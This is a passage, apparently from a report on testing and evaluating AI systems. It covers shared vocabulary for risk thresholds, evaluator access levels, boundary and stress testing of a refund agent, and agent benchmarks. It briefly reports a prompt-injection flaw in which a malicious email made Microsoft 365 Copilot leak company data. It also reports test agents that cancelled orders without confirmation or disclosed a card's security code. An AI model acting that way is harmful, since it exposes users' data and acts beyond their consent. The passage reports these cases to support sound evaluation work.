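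If a human thief copies the weights instead, and nobody is hurt, the developer still has five days to report to the AI Office but need not tell California or New York. The definition that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was wider, and included stolen weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Aligning New York's law with California's made the two easier to follow together, but it also removed the duty to report such thefts. A common definition can therefore reduce what regulators learn if lawmakers adopt the narrower of two options.

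In both cases, the company that developed the model has the duty to report. A shop that uses the model to pay refunds does not have to report under any of the three, and nobody would have to report an agent that paid a customer £40 twice.

### Is it too early for a standard?

The main argument against early standardisation is that it could preserve a mistake. Anthropic used to define "AI Safety Levels" with specific lists of controls. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and wants developers to argue that their systems are safe, by whatever method fits. If a law had copied the lists from 2023, companies might now be spending money on controls that no longer suited their models. Gekker and colleagues also worry about fixing terms too soon. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is, and without common criteria an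 outsider can hardly compare their assessments.

The living glossary they propose answers part of this objection, because its editors can change it as the field changes. But every version needs a date. "High" in a test report from 2026 will be ambiguous if OpenAI changes the definition in 2027. A legislature would also be unwise to base a duty on a web page that could change at any time, but a law could refer to one dated version.

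The glossary would list every current meaning of a term, so its entry for "catastrophic risk" would include both California's numbers and Anthropic's plain meaning. A regulator would still have to decide which one to adopt.

A crosswalk, a table that maps the terms of one vocabulary to those of another, is more useful for comparing test results. It should also show how well each pair matches, since a table with only two columns of terms would suggest that High and CB-1 were the same. A few rows might look like this:

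| First term | Second term | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI: Tier 3, cyber offence | Same | The wording is nearly identical |
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Anthropic: CB-1 | Overlapping | Only High covers weapons too small for catastrophe; only CB-1 covers help with obtaining a weapon |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | SB 53: theft of weights that causes injury | Broader | The EU code does not require an injury |
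| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Anthropic | No match | Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* comes close to a crosswalk. It compares the policies of twelve developers by their components, such as capability thresholds. But it uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, and both companies have since replaced them. A crosswalk therefore has to be updated regularly and include version numbers in every row. A crosswalk is still the best place to start, because no company has to change its definitions first, and the rows marked "overlapping" or "no match" show which terms most need standardizing.

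### Making "appropriate access" precise

Some vague phrases are already in force and need a clearer meaning before a standard exists. The EU code asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this into categories that people can check. They divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get.

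| Level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the output | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | A significant increase in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including further training of the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

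Time matters as much as the other two. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators might get no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo had less than a week to examine Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design new tests, fix faults in old ones and repeat runs. If a report mentioned only "white-box access", readers wouldn't know if the team had only two days.

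The three levels combine aspects that need not go together. An evaluator might receive the full weights but no information about the training data, which fits neither AL1 nor AL3. Reports would be clearer if they stated each aspect separately and used the level only as a summary. The match with the EU code is the researchers' own interpretation, which they expect to change as practice improves.

RUSI's three-level scale, published four months later, differs from this one. RUSI allows further training at its second level, whereas Charnock and colleagues list it under white-box access. An evaluator who can retrain a model without seeing its weights could therefore be at level 2 on RUSI's scale and partly at level 3 on the other. Both scales are clearer than the word "appropriate", but a contract would have to name the one it uses.

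### Two precedents from other fields

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software flaws, spread because it required people to agree on very little. In the 1990s, security tools used different names for the same flaw, so a company with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. In January 1999, David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, proposed a common list in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*. The first public version, released that year, had 321 entries, each with an identifier, a short description and references. Software companies could keep their own names and severity ratings and add the CVE identifier.

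Shared identifiers let people cooperate without first agreeing on how to classify flaws or which ones matter most. Hundreds of organisations can now assign these identifiers. When researchers found in 2025 that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data, the flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and everyone could refer to it without agreeing on whether to call it prompt injection.

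But a CVE identifier does not show how serious a flaw is, and the list has never been complete. NIST adds severity scores and other details in a separate database, where a large backlog built up in 2024. The CVE programme also depends on American government money, which nearly ran out in April 2025 before officials extended the contract. CVE also fits AI only partly. A flaw in Copilot affects one product, and its maker can repair it, but a tendency to believe forged receipts may appear in many models, and a developer may reduce it without removing it.

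SAE J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering association SAE International, shows the advantages and the danger of numbered levels. SAE published it in 2014 with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself wherever a person could). The standard is free to download, and its numbers were easy for journalists and politicians to remember. In 2016, the US road safety agency replaced its own scale with SAE's, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to use it too.

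The levels describe how a car and its driver divide the driving. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, no one needs to take over, but the car may work only in a small area.

A driving automation level describes what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. It does not measure how often the feature fails. A slow shuttle that can drive only around one campus may be at Level 4, while a car that handles most motorways stays at Level 2 because its driver must supervise. Many people nevertheless read the levels as a ranking of quality or safety, and manufacturers have advertised "Level 2+", which is not in the standard.

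Readers could easily make the same mistake with AI developers' levels, taking "Critical" to mean that a model is bound to cause a disaster, or "AL3" to mean that an evaluation was good. Each label should therefore appear with what it measures, as in "Critical cyber capability before safeguards", and with the test conditions.

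## How does boundary testing find where behaviour changes?

Boundary testing checks whether a system's behaviour changes at a threshold that a company has set, such as a £100 refund limit or a level like "Critical". It can also look for changes where nobody has set a threshold. The method comes from ordinary software, where a program usually gives the same answer to the same input and a tester can easily measure how far apart two inputs are. Neither is true of most AI agents, so testers have had to adapt the method.

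### Boundary value analysis in ordinary software

Suppose a programmer writes a few lines of ordinary code, with no model involved, to approve refunds up to and including £100. If the code handles £20 correctly, it will almost certainly handle £21 correctly too, because both amounts take the same path through it. A tester can therefore divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try one or two from each group.

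Mistakes often occur at the edges of these groups. A programmer who types "less than 100" instead of "less than or equal to 100" creates a fault that affects only one amount, £100.00. Choosing inputs on and next to an edge is called boundary value analysis. Researchers described it in the early 1980s, and textbooks still teach it because programmers still make these "off-by-one" errors (Feldt and Dobslaw, 2019, *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*).

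The tester needs to know where the boundary should be. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) defines boundary value testing as checking whether the expected and actual boundaries coincide. It adds a step called exploration, in which a tool proposes inputs where the behaviour may change, and people use them to correct or extend their list of expected boundaries.

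### Three kinds of limit in an AI system

An AI system can have documented limits, limits to the conditions it has been tested in, and limits that nobody knows about until its behaviour changes.

| Kind of limit | Example for the refund agent | What a test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Specified, in a policy, permission or law | £100 on an order | Whether the behaviour changes at the written line |
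| Edge of the tested operating conditions | The shop has tried only claims in pounds, in conversations of up to ten messages | Whether the agent hands over a claim in euros, and what it does if it keeps the claim |
| Observed | The agent starts to add up prices wrongly when an order has more than 30 items | Where the change occurs, and whether it is a fault |

A system may still work past the edge of the tested conditions. The agent may handle euros well, but the shop has no evidence that it does.

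An observed limit can be harmless or even sensible. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that refuses to book a flight for a past date, although its policy contains no such rule. The model infers the rule from general knowledge. The airline would probably be happy with this, but it should know that the rule depends on the model and could disappear when a supplier updates the model.

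### The refund agent at £100

The shop's limit is specified, so the tester knows where to start. The numbers below are invented. The tester sends the same claim 200 times at each of four amounts, changing nothing else, and uses the payment records to count how often the agent pays without asking staff.

| Amount | Correct action | Paid | Approval rate | Plot (one block is about 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
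| £99.99 | Pay | 198 of 200 | 99% | ████████████████████ |
| £100.00 | Pay | 164 of 200 | 82% | ████████████████ |
| £100.01 | Pass to staff | 46 of 200 | 23% | █████ |
| £101.00 | Pass to staff | 6 of 200 | 3% | █ |

The bars in the plot slope down, whereas a working limit would produce two full bars followed by two empty ones. At £100.00 the agent makes 36 customers wait unnecessarily, and at £100.01 it makes 46 unauthorised payments. The slope also suggests that the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, because a limit in the payment service would leave the last two bars empty.

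It takes many runs to estimate precisely how often the system pays. With 46 payments in 200 runs, the true rate at £100.01 is probably between 18% and 29%, whereas 2 payments in 10 runs would leave a range of about 6% to 51%.

When answers vary, the tester also has to decide what "the boundary" means. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, place a model's boundary at the prompts it passes about half the time. They send each prompt 40 times and score it by this formula, where *p* is the share of passes:

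score = 1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

A prompt that the model passes 20 times out of 40 scores 1, and one that it passes every time scores 0. This is a sensible way to compare models, because prompts that a model always passes or always fails give little information about where its ability ends. But the shop also has to know how wide the slope is. The refund agent's approval rate crosses 50% between £100.00 and £100.01, exactly where the shop set its limit, yet the agent often does the wrong thing on both sides of it.

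Random tests would be a poor way to find this fault. Suppose that an agent's errors all lie between £100 and £101, and that the tester picks 1,000 amounts at random between £0 and £1,000. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in that band, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

It takes about 3,000 random tests to bring the chance of missing the mistake down to 5%. If the agent makes the mistake in only a quarter of the runs inside the band, 1,000 random tests miss it about 78% of the time. A tester who knew the limit could send eleven claims for £100.50 and would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one wrong payment. Random tests are still useful because the agent could have an unexpected fault at £640 that testing around £100 would never find.

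### Searching for an unknown limit

If the shop had inherited the agent without its instructions, the tester would have to find the limit first. One way is to keep halving the range. The agent pays £1 and passes on £1,000, so the tester tries £500, then £750 if the agent pays or £250 if it passes the request on. Finding the limit to within a penny takes 17 steps, or 680 conversations at 40 runs per step. This works only if the behaviour changes once. If the agent paid up to £100, refused up to £300 and then paid again up to £400, the tester could find the limit at £100 or the one at £400 and miss the other.

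Feldt and Dobslaw propose a more general measure, which they base on the derivative in calculus. For two inputs *a* and *b*, they divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

difference quotient = distance(output for *a*, output for *b*) ÷ distance(*a*, *b*)

The program derivative at *a* is this quotient when *b* is the input nearest to *a*. A high value means that a tiny change in the input changed the output a lot. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021), a tutorial chapter, plots the derivative of a date function for all days and months of 2021. The high values lie along the edges of the calendar, such as the step from 28 February to the nonexistent 29th.

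For the refund agent, whose answers vary, the tester can use the approval rate as the output:

| Pair of amounts | Change in approval rate | Change in amount | Quotient | Quotient for a correct agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £99.99 and £100.00 | 0.17 | £0.01 | 17 | 0 |
| £100.00 and £100.01 | 0.59 | £0.01 | 59 | 100 |
| £100.01 and £101.00 | 0.20 | £0.99 | 0.2 | 0 |

The peak is in the right place but too low, and the 17 beside it shows that the change begins too early. The measure identifies where behaviour changes, but only somebody who knows the policy can tell whether that is the right place. An agent that had misread its limit as £150 would have an equally sharp peak at £150.

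### DeepJanus and the frontier of behaviours

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of near-identical inputs where a neural network gets one right and the other wrong. Riccio and Tonella call these pairs the frontier of behaviours. They tried DeepJanus on a program that reads handwritten digits and one that keeps a simulated car in its lane.

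The search starts from an input that the system handles correctly, such as a road on which the car stays in its lane. DeepJanus copies the road and slightly moves one of the points that define the copy's shape. For handwritten digits, it bends the pen strokes, so the result still looks like handwriting, whereas tools that alter single pixels tend to produce blurred, noisy images. DeepJanus then runs the system on both versions and scores each. The car's score is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre, so it is negative if the car leaves the lane. If one score is positive and the other negative, the pair is on the frontier. Over many rounds, DeepJanus favours pairs whose members are close to each other. It also favours pairs unlike those it already has, because otherwise it might return the same bend many times.

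A failure matters only if the system was supposed to handle the input. Riccio and Tonella call the set of inputs a system should handle its validity domain. To judge which roads were valid, they used American design guidelines, which set a minimum radius of 47 feet for a bend at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. For digits, they asked 20 online workers to read the images that the program had misread. They tested a well-trained and a poorly trained version of each system.

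| System | Version | Failing inputs examined | Inputs it should have handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | Well trained | 90 | 69 |
| Digit reader | Poorly trained | 90 | 82 |
| Lane keeping | Well trained | 142 | 1 |
| Lane keeping | Poorly trained | 229 | 56 |

With one exception, the well-trained car left its lane only on bends tighter than the minimum radius for road design, and the exception met that minimum by less than five inches. The poorly trained car failed on 56 acceptable roads. The contrast is weaker for digits. The better program scored 99.11% on the usual test, but people could still read most of the frontier images that it got wrong. DeepJanus searches for mistakes, so 69 out of 90 is not an error rate, and only one worker judged each image. Still, the result shows that a very accurate program can have faults close to ordinary inputs.

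Riccio and Tonella also measured how far the frontier lies from a very easy input, such as a straight road. The frontier was further away for the better systems, but the difference was not statistically significant for the roads on which the car failed.

DeepJanus needs to be able to change an input in small steps and measure how close the system came to failing. It can do both with roads, but there is no obvious way to do either with a customer's message.

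### Limits with several dimensions

The £100 limit applies to the whole order, and a customer can ask for several refunds on one order. If the customer asks for £60.00 and later for £40.00, the agent should pay both. If the second request is for £40.01, the agent should pass that request to staff. With two refunds, the boundary is where the amounts add up to £100. A tester who tries only single refunds can't find out whether the agent adds up refunds on the same order.

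Feldt and Dobslaw used a similar example to show that their measure works in two dimensions. Their program adds two numbers, and should reject negative inputs and any input or sum of 6 or more. They plotted the quotient over a grid of inputs, without looking at the code, and the accepted inputs formed a triangle. A faulty version, which allowed sums of 7 or more, had a visibly larger area. This was one toy problem in a short research note, but mapping split refunds in the same way would reveal an agent that forgets earlier payments.

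Each added factor multiplies the number of tests. If the tester tries ten values for each of two refunds, ten time gaps between them and ten ways of wording the request, there are 10,000 combinations, and running each one 40 times would take 400,000 conversations. That is too many to plot, so recent tools choose which combinations to try.

*AgentAssay* (2026) stays close to the classical method. It lists the smallest and largest values that each of an agent's tools accepts, and measures what share of them the tests have reached. This is useful for finding gaps in the tests, but it counts only tool calls, so it leaves out a test in which the agent correctly passes a £100.01 claim to staff without calling the payment tool.

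The order of events in a conversation can also form a boundary. For example, an agent should cancel a booking only after the customer confirms. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool built to find such boundaries through the chat window alone. It first holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations with an agent. A language model labels each reply with the step it represents, such as "request confirmation", and the tool maps which step follows which. It then writes tests that bring the conversation to a particular step and do something awkward there, such as withdrawing the request.

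They tried it on simulated agents for an airline, a shop, a telecoms company and a bank, all running on the same DeepSeek model. They confirmed that the agent was at fault in 43 of about 1,000 boundary test runs. In one, the customer withdrew at the confirmation step, but the shop's agent had already cancelled a $360.55 order and said it could not undo the cancellation. In another, the bank's agent read out a card's stored security code to a customer who had given the wrong one.

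AdaT², by largely the same team, starts from rules that the agent states in its replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class". It combines each rule with an instruction for changing a test, for example to approve only part of a proposed change. In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions gave 11,466 combinations, but the tool could try only 400. It therefore prioritises rules unlike those it has already used, and learns as it runs which instructions tend to produce usable tests. Tests made by combining rules with instructions revealed 10 of the 12 agent faults that an expert confirmed.

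With both tools, Lin and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the written boundaries the tests reached had a test on each side. This matters because an agent that refused every request would pass every test where refusal is correct. The shop would need to add the missing tests, which is easy for £100.00 and £100.01 but harder for a rule about identity checks.

### When nobody knows the right answer

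A test needs an oracle, a rule or judge that decides whether the behaviour was correct. For the refund limit, the payment record can serve as the oracle. For many other questions, no such record exists, or paying people to judge thousands of cases would cost too much. Testers call this the oracle problem.

AgentEval uses a language model as the judge and gives it only the conversation. This suits an outside tester, but a tool could change a refund amount without leaving any trace in the chat, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. When they planted faults in the agents' instructions, the tests caught 28 of 32 on average, but only 17 of 29 faults planted in the agents' tools. The judge can also report faults that don't exist. In 81 runs of boundary tests, both the judge and a second model with access to the agent's code reported a failure, but people confirmed only 43 of these failures. A shop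 that tests its own agent should therefore check the payment records as well as the chat.

Taking expected answers from the agent's own replies can also hide the agent's errors. If the agent consistently tells customers that its limit is £150, a tool that learns the rules from those replies will mark a payment of £140 as correct, even if the real limit is lower.

Metamorphic testing, proposed in 1998, lets testers find errors without knowing the correct answer, by comparing two of a program's answers. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of squaring a number. A tester may not know the square of a large number, but does know that the number and its negative must have the same square. If the program gives different results for the two, at least one is wrong.

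The shop could use relations like these:

- If the tester rewords a claim without changing its meaning, the decision should stay the same.
- If the agent passes an £80 claim to staff because the receipt looks doubtful, it should not pay £90 on the same receipt.

The tester doesn't have to know whether the claim was genuine in either case, and can use the same relation for any number of claims. But an agent that paid every claim would satisfy both relations, so they can't replace the test at £100.01.

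If the agent approves a certain claim in 80% of runs, however the customer words it, single runs of two different wordings will still disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The tester should compare each wording's approval rate over many runs, because a difference between two single runs may be random.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested 36 relations on three language models, including GPT-4. In around 550,000 comparisons, the models violated the relation 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% of the time for the worst relation. The group checked 937 violations by hand, and Terragni reports that about 62% were real mistakes. If that sample was typical, the true failure rate was nearer 11%. The rest were false alarms, which arise when, for instance, a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning. *LLMORPH*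 (2026), a paper on the group's tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The models tested are now several generations old, so the 18% figure is weak evidence about current ones. False alarms will remain a problem even with better models, because they come mostly from the ambiguity of language.

These methods also count as security tests. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) covers how to design tests, decide when testing is sufficient, and judge the results. It lists metamorphic testing under design, because the tester uses a relation to choose the next input, and under judging, because the same relation is the rule for comparing the answers. Alongside it, the report lists differential testing, in which the tester gives the same input to two systems and investigates any disagreement.

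The ETSI document's table of contents has no heading for boundary value analysis. It lists "neuron boundary coverage", but that concerns the numbers inside a neural network, not refund limits. A shop that orders "boundary tests" from a supplier should say which kind it wants. The document is also limited to machine-learning components and excludes tests of how they work with the rest of a system, so it doesn't cover the link between the refund agent's model and the payment service.

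### Texts without distances and rules without lines

The program derivative needs a distance between inputs, but there is no natural way to measure the distance between two texts. "Refund my order" and "Do not refund my order" differ by two words but have opposite meanings, while "I'd like my hundred pounds back" and "Please return £100" share no words but mean the same thing. Feldt and Dobslaw suggest using compression software. If two texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they have a lot in common. This works for any kind of data, but *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) warns that common compression programs may do badly on short strings, and customers' messages are often short. Compression also measures shared characters, not shared meaning. When inputs have many dimensions, it can be unclear which input is nearest, so Feldt and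 Dobslaw think comparing chosen pairs may be more useful than calculating a derivative at every point.

Testers also cannot calculate the whole boundary from the model itself, so they have to use samples or approximations. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a language model's decision boundary exactly, but concludes that computing it could be impossible in practice because the model chooses from a large vocabulary at every step.

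In a conversation, two identical requests can fall on different sides of a boundary. A bank in the AdaT² tests allows one increase of a card's cash limit in 24 hours, so the agent should grant the first request and refuse a second within that period, even though the customer types the same words. The distance between the messages is zero, so dividing by it gives no usable quotient. The tester would have to include the account's history in the input.

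Better tools won't solve the problem of vague policies. If the shop tells its agent to refund "reasonable" delivery costs, the policy sets no amount at which the agent's behaviour should change. Testing tools tend to fill such gaps with assumptions. In the AdaT² study, the expected behaviour in between 22% and 36% of AgentEval's tests came from general knowledge rather than the agent's written rules or code. Language models also disagree about which tests are valid. When three of them judged 60 tests, the best agreed with a human expert on 85% and the other two on about 65%.

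The shop can still test part of a vague rule. It could ask ten staff which delivery costs they would refund. If all ten would refund £5, none would refund £40, and they disagree about £15, the tester can count refusing £5 or refunding £40 as a failure. At £15, the tester can only report what the agent does, and the shop has to decide whether to write a clearer rule.

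## How does stress testing expose failures under unexpected conditions?

Stress testing comes from older branches of engineering. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation standards that require testing hardware under extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning, and to chemical plants, where engineers study how a small deviation in a process could spread. In these fields, a robust system degrades gradually instead of failing all at once.

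### The procedure

The tester first writes down the normal conditions and measures how well the system works under them. For the shop's refund agent, these might be up to 50 conversations at once, legible receipts, tools that reply within two seconds, and conversations of at most ten messages. Without this baseline, the tester couldn't tell whether the stress caused a failure or the agent makes the same mistake under normal conditions.

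The tester next chooses the stressors, which are the conditions to make worse. Past incidents and a list of everything the agent depends on are good sources of ideas. The tester should set the severity levels in advance, to avoid the temptation to stop just before the results look bad.

| Stressor | Mild version | Severe version | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 100 conversations at once | 400 conversations at once | Reply more slowly, without mixing up customers |
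| Degraded inputs | A slightly blurred receipt | A receipt that is barely legible | Ask for a better photo if it can't read the amount |
| Missing information | No delivery date in the order record | No order record | Ask the customer, or pass the claim to staff |
| Conflicting instructions | The customer changes her mind about which item to return | Two versions of the refund policy with different limits | Confirm the item with the customer; ask staff which limit applies |
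| Tool faults | One slow reply from the payment service | The payment goes through but the confirmation is lost | Check for the payment before trying again |
| Long tasks | A claim that takes 20 messages | A claim that takes 200 messages over three weeks | Keep track of what it has already paid |

The tester then raises one stressor at a time, repeats each level many times, and records both when the agent fails and how. An agent that replies late costs the shop less than one that pays twice. Finally, the tester returns to normal conditions and keeps measuring, to see whether the agent recovers. A load test might produce these invented results:

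| Stage | Conversations at once | Correct outcomes | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 97% | Unnecessary handover to staff |
| Raised | 200 | 90% | Late replies |
| Raised again | 400 | 58% | Refunds promised but not paid |
| Restored, after ten minutes | 50 | 81% | Refunds paid twice |
| Restored, after an hour | 50 | 97% | Unnecessary handover to staff |

The double payments begin only after the load falls, when the software processes a backlog of old payment requests that the agent has already repeated. A tester who stopped at 400 conversations would have missed this failure, which was the most expensive.

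### Graded corruption

Two laboratories cannot compare their results if a test condition is described only as "a slightly blurred receipt". *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) solved this problem for image recognition by defining 15 kinds of image damage, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each with five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied them to the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to create 75 versions of the test, together called ImageNet-C. They discouraged researchers from training models on ImageNet-C because the test should show how a model copes with damage that was not in its training data.

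Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others. Fog, for example, often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five levels ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same levels

The average over all 15 kinds of damage is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7%. But ResNet-50 is also better at recognising undamaged images, with an error rate of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compare how much each network's error rate rises:

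relative corruption error = sum of the rises in the model's error rate ÷ sum of the rises in AlexNet's error rate

Suppose that for one kind of damage, AlexNet averages 80% errors and ResNet-50 averages 62%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 62 ÷ 80, or 78%. But its error rate has risen by 38.1 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5 from their rates on clean images, so its relative corruption error is 104%. ResNet-50's actual average relative corruption error was 105%. The newer network made fewer mistakes on damaged images only because it made fewer mistakes in general. Some other designs did better, including ResNeXt-101, which had an error rate of 21.0% on clean images and a relative corruption error of 80.1%.

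The shop needs the first measure to choose a receipt reader, and the second to predict how far the reader's accuracy will fall when customers send worse photos. Neither measures resistance to attack, because Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged over common kinds of damage, whereas an attacker looks for the one small change that a particular model handles worst.

Other researchers adopted ImageNet-C, but their results were not fully comparable, even with fixed severity levels and a published scoring formula. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that different papers had prepared the images in slightly different ways, and names the earlier paper from which it took its data format and AlexNet figures. A test report should likewise note such differences and name the source of its data format and comparison figures.

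### Models with equal scores can fail differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used ImageNet-C to study a different problem. Developers usually test a model on examples that they held back from its training data. If *f* is the model, *x* an input and *y* the right answer, this test estimates the model's risk:

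risk(*f*) = average of loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) over examples like the training data

A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that have nearly the same low risk (the average penalty for wrong answers) but behave differently on other inputs. The usual test doesn't distinguish between these models, so which one the developer gets depends on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

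They then trained ResNet-50 fifty times with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The damaged images were at the highest severity level.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
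| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models were almost equally accurate on undamaged images, but their accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A model's accuracy on undamaged images gave little indication of how it would do under stress. A larger and more accurate network had the same problem, but with contrast instead of pixelation.

D'Amour and colleagues also found this effect in a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained ten versions, again changing only the random starting point. The versions differed more in performance on photos from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, so a hospital with that camera could receive a better or worse version by chance.

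A supplier who retrains the shop's receipt checker has therefore delivered a new product, even if the data, code and accuracy are the same, so the shop should repeat its stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. The shop could compare groups of receipts (by language, for example), try a new set (photos from a new phone), or alter one receipt and see whether the decision changes. Recent agent benchmarks use the third kind when they reword a request. However, they compare different models or repeated runs and do not retrain one model fifty times, which would be extremely expensive for a large language model.

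### Searching for the most likely failure

Testing at fixed levels works well for a single kind of damage, but many failures need a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and others introduced the method in 2015.

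The tester provides a simulator, a definition of failure, and a probability for each disturbance in each situation. The method assumes that disturbances at different times are independent, so the probability of a whole sequence is a product. The search looks for the sequence that ends in failure and has the highest value of:

*p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is the first disturbance, *s*₁ is the state of the simulation when it happens, and so on. Suppose the refund agent pays twice if a payment times out (2%) and the customer then repeats her request (30%). This sequence has a probability of 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. The agent also pays twice after three separate outages in a row. Each outage has a probability of 1%, so this sequence has a probability of one in a million. The search should return the first sequence, because it is 6,000 times as likely.

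Trying every sequence would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work best. Their version builds a tree of possible sequences and runs most of its simulations on promising branches, but still tries neglected ones occasionally. It doesn't require knowledge of how the system works inside.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They simulated encounters between two and three aircraft, searched for likely scenarios in which aircraft nearly collided, and reported the ones they found to the developers. They also looked for cases in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The shop could make the same comparison whenever a supplier updates the agent's model, to find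 claims that only the new version gets wrong.

The method cannot prove that a system is safe, since a search may miss a failure. Its estimates of how likely a failure is are also only as good as the tester's probabilities. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and replaced the tree with a neural network, which found likelier failures more efficiently. It left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians for later work. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. The probabilities would be harder to obtain for a refund agent, because engineers can measure how often the wind blows at a certain speed, but nobody has an equally good model of what an angry customer will type.

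### Stress tests of AI agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 apply fixed stressors to agents. Gupta's ReliabilityBench, whose faults and small scale came up earlier, also rewords tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tested far more models.

| | Gupta | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
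| Tasks | 20, in four simulated settings | 165 research tasks (GAIA) and 26 airline customer-service tasks (τ-bench) |
| Runs per task | 2 in each condition | 5 |
| Changes of wording | Synonyms, a different order, irrelevant details, corrections halfway through | Five casual versions of each task, with typos and abbreviations |
| Faults | Timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies, changed formats, outdated data | Timeouts, server errors, rate limits, network failures, and incomplete, garbled or empty replies |
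| Share of tool calls with a fault | 17.5% | 20%, before retries |

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of data without changing its meaning, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

In Gupta's tests, agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of runs (155 of 160) with the original wording and 88.1% (141 of 160) with the most heavily altered wording. Both figures combine runs with and without faults. The paper gives 84.0% for altered wording combined with faults. It also gives 96.9% for runs with neither stressor, but there were only 80 such runs, and no whole number of successes out of 80 comes to 96.9%. The published figures therefore don't show how much more harm the combination did than each stressor alone.

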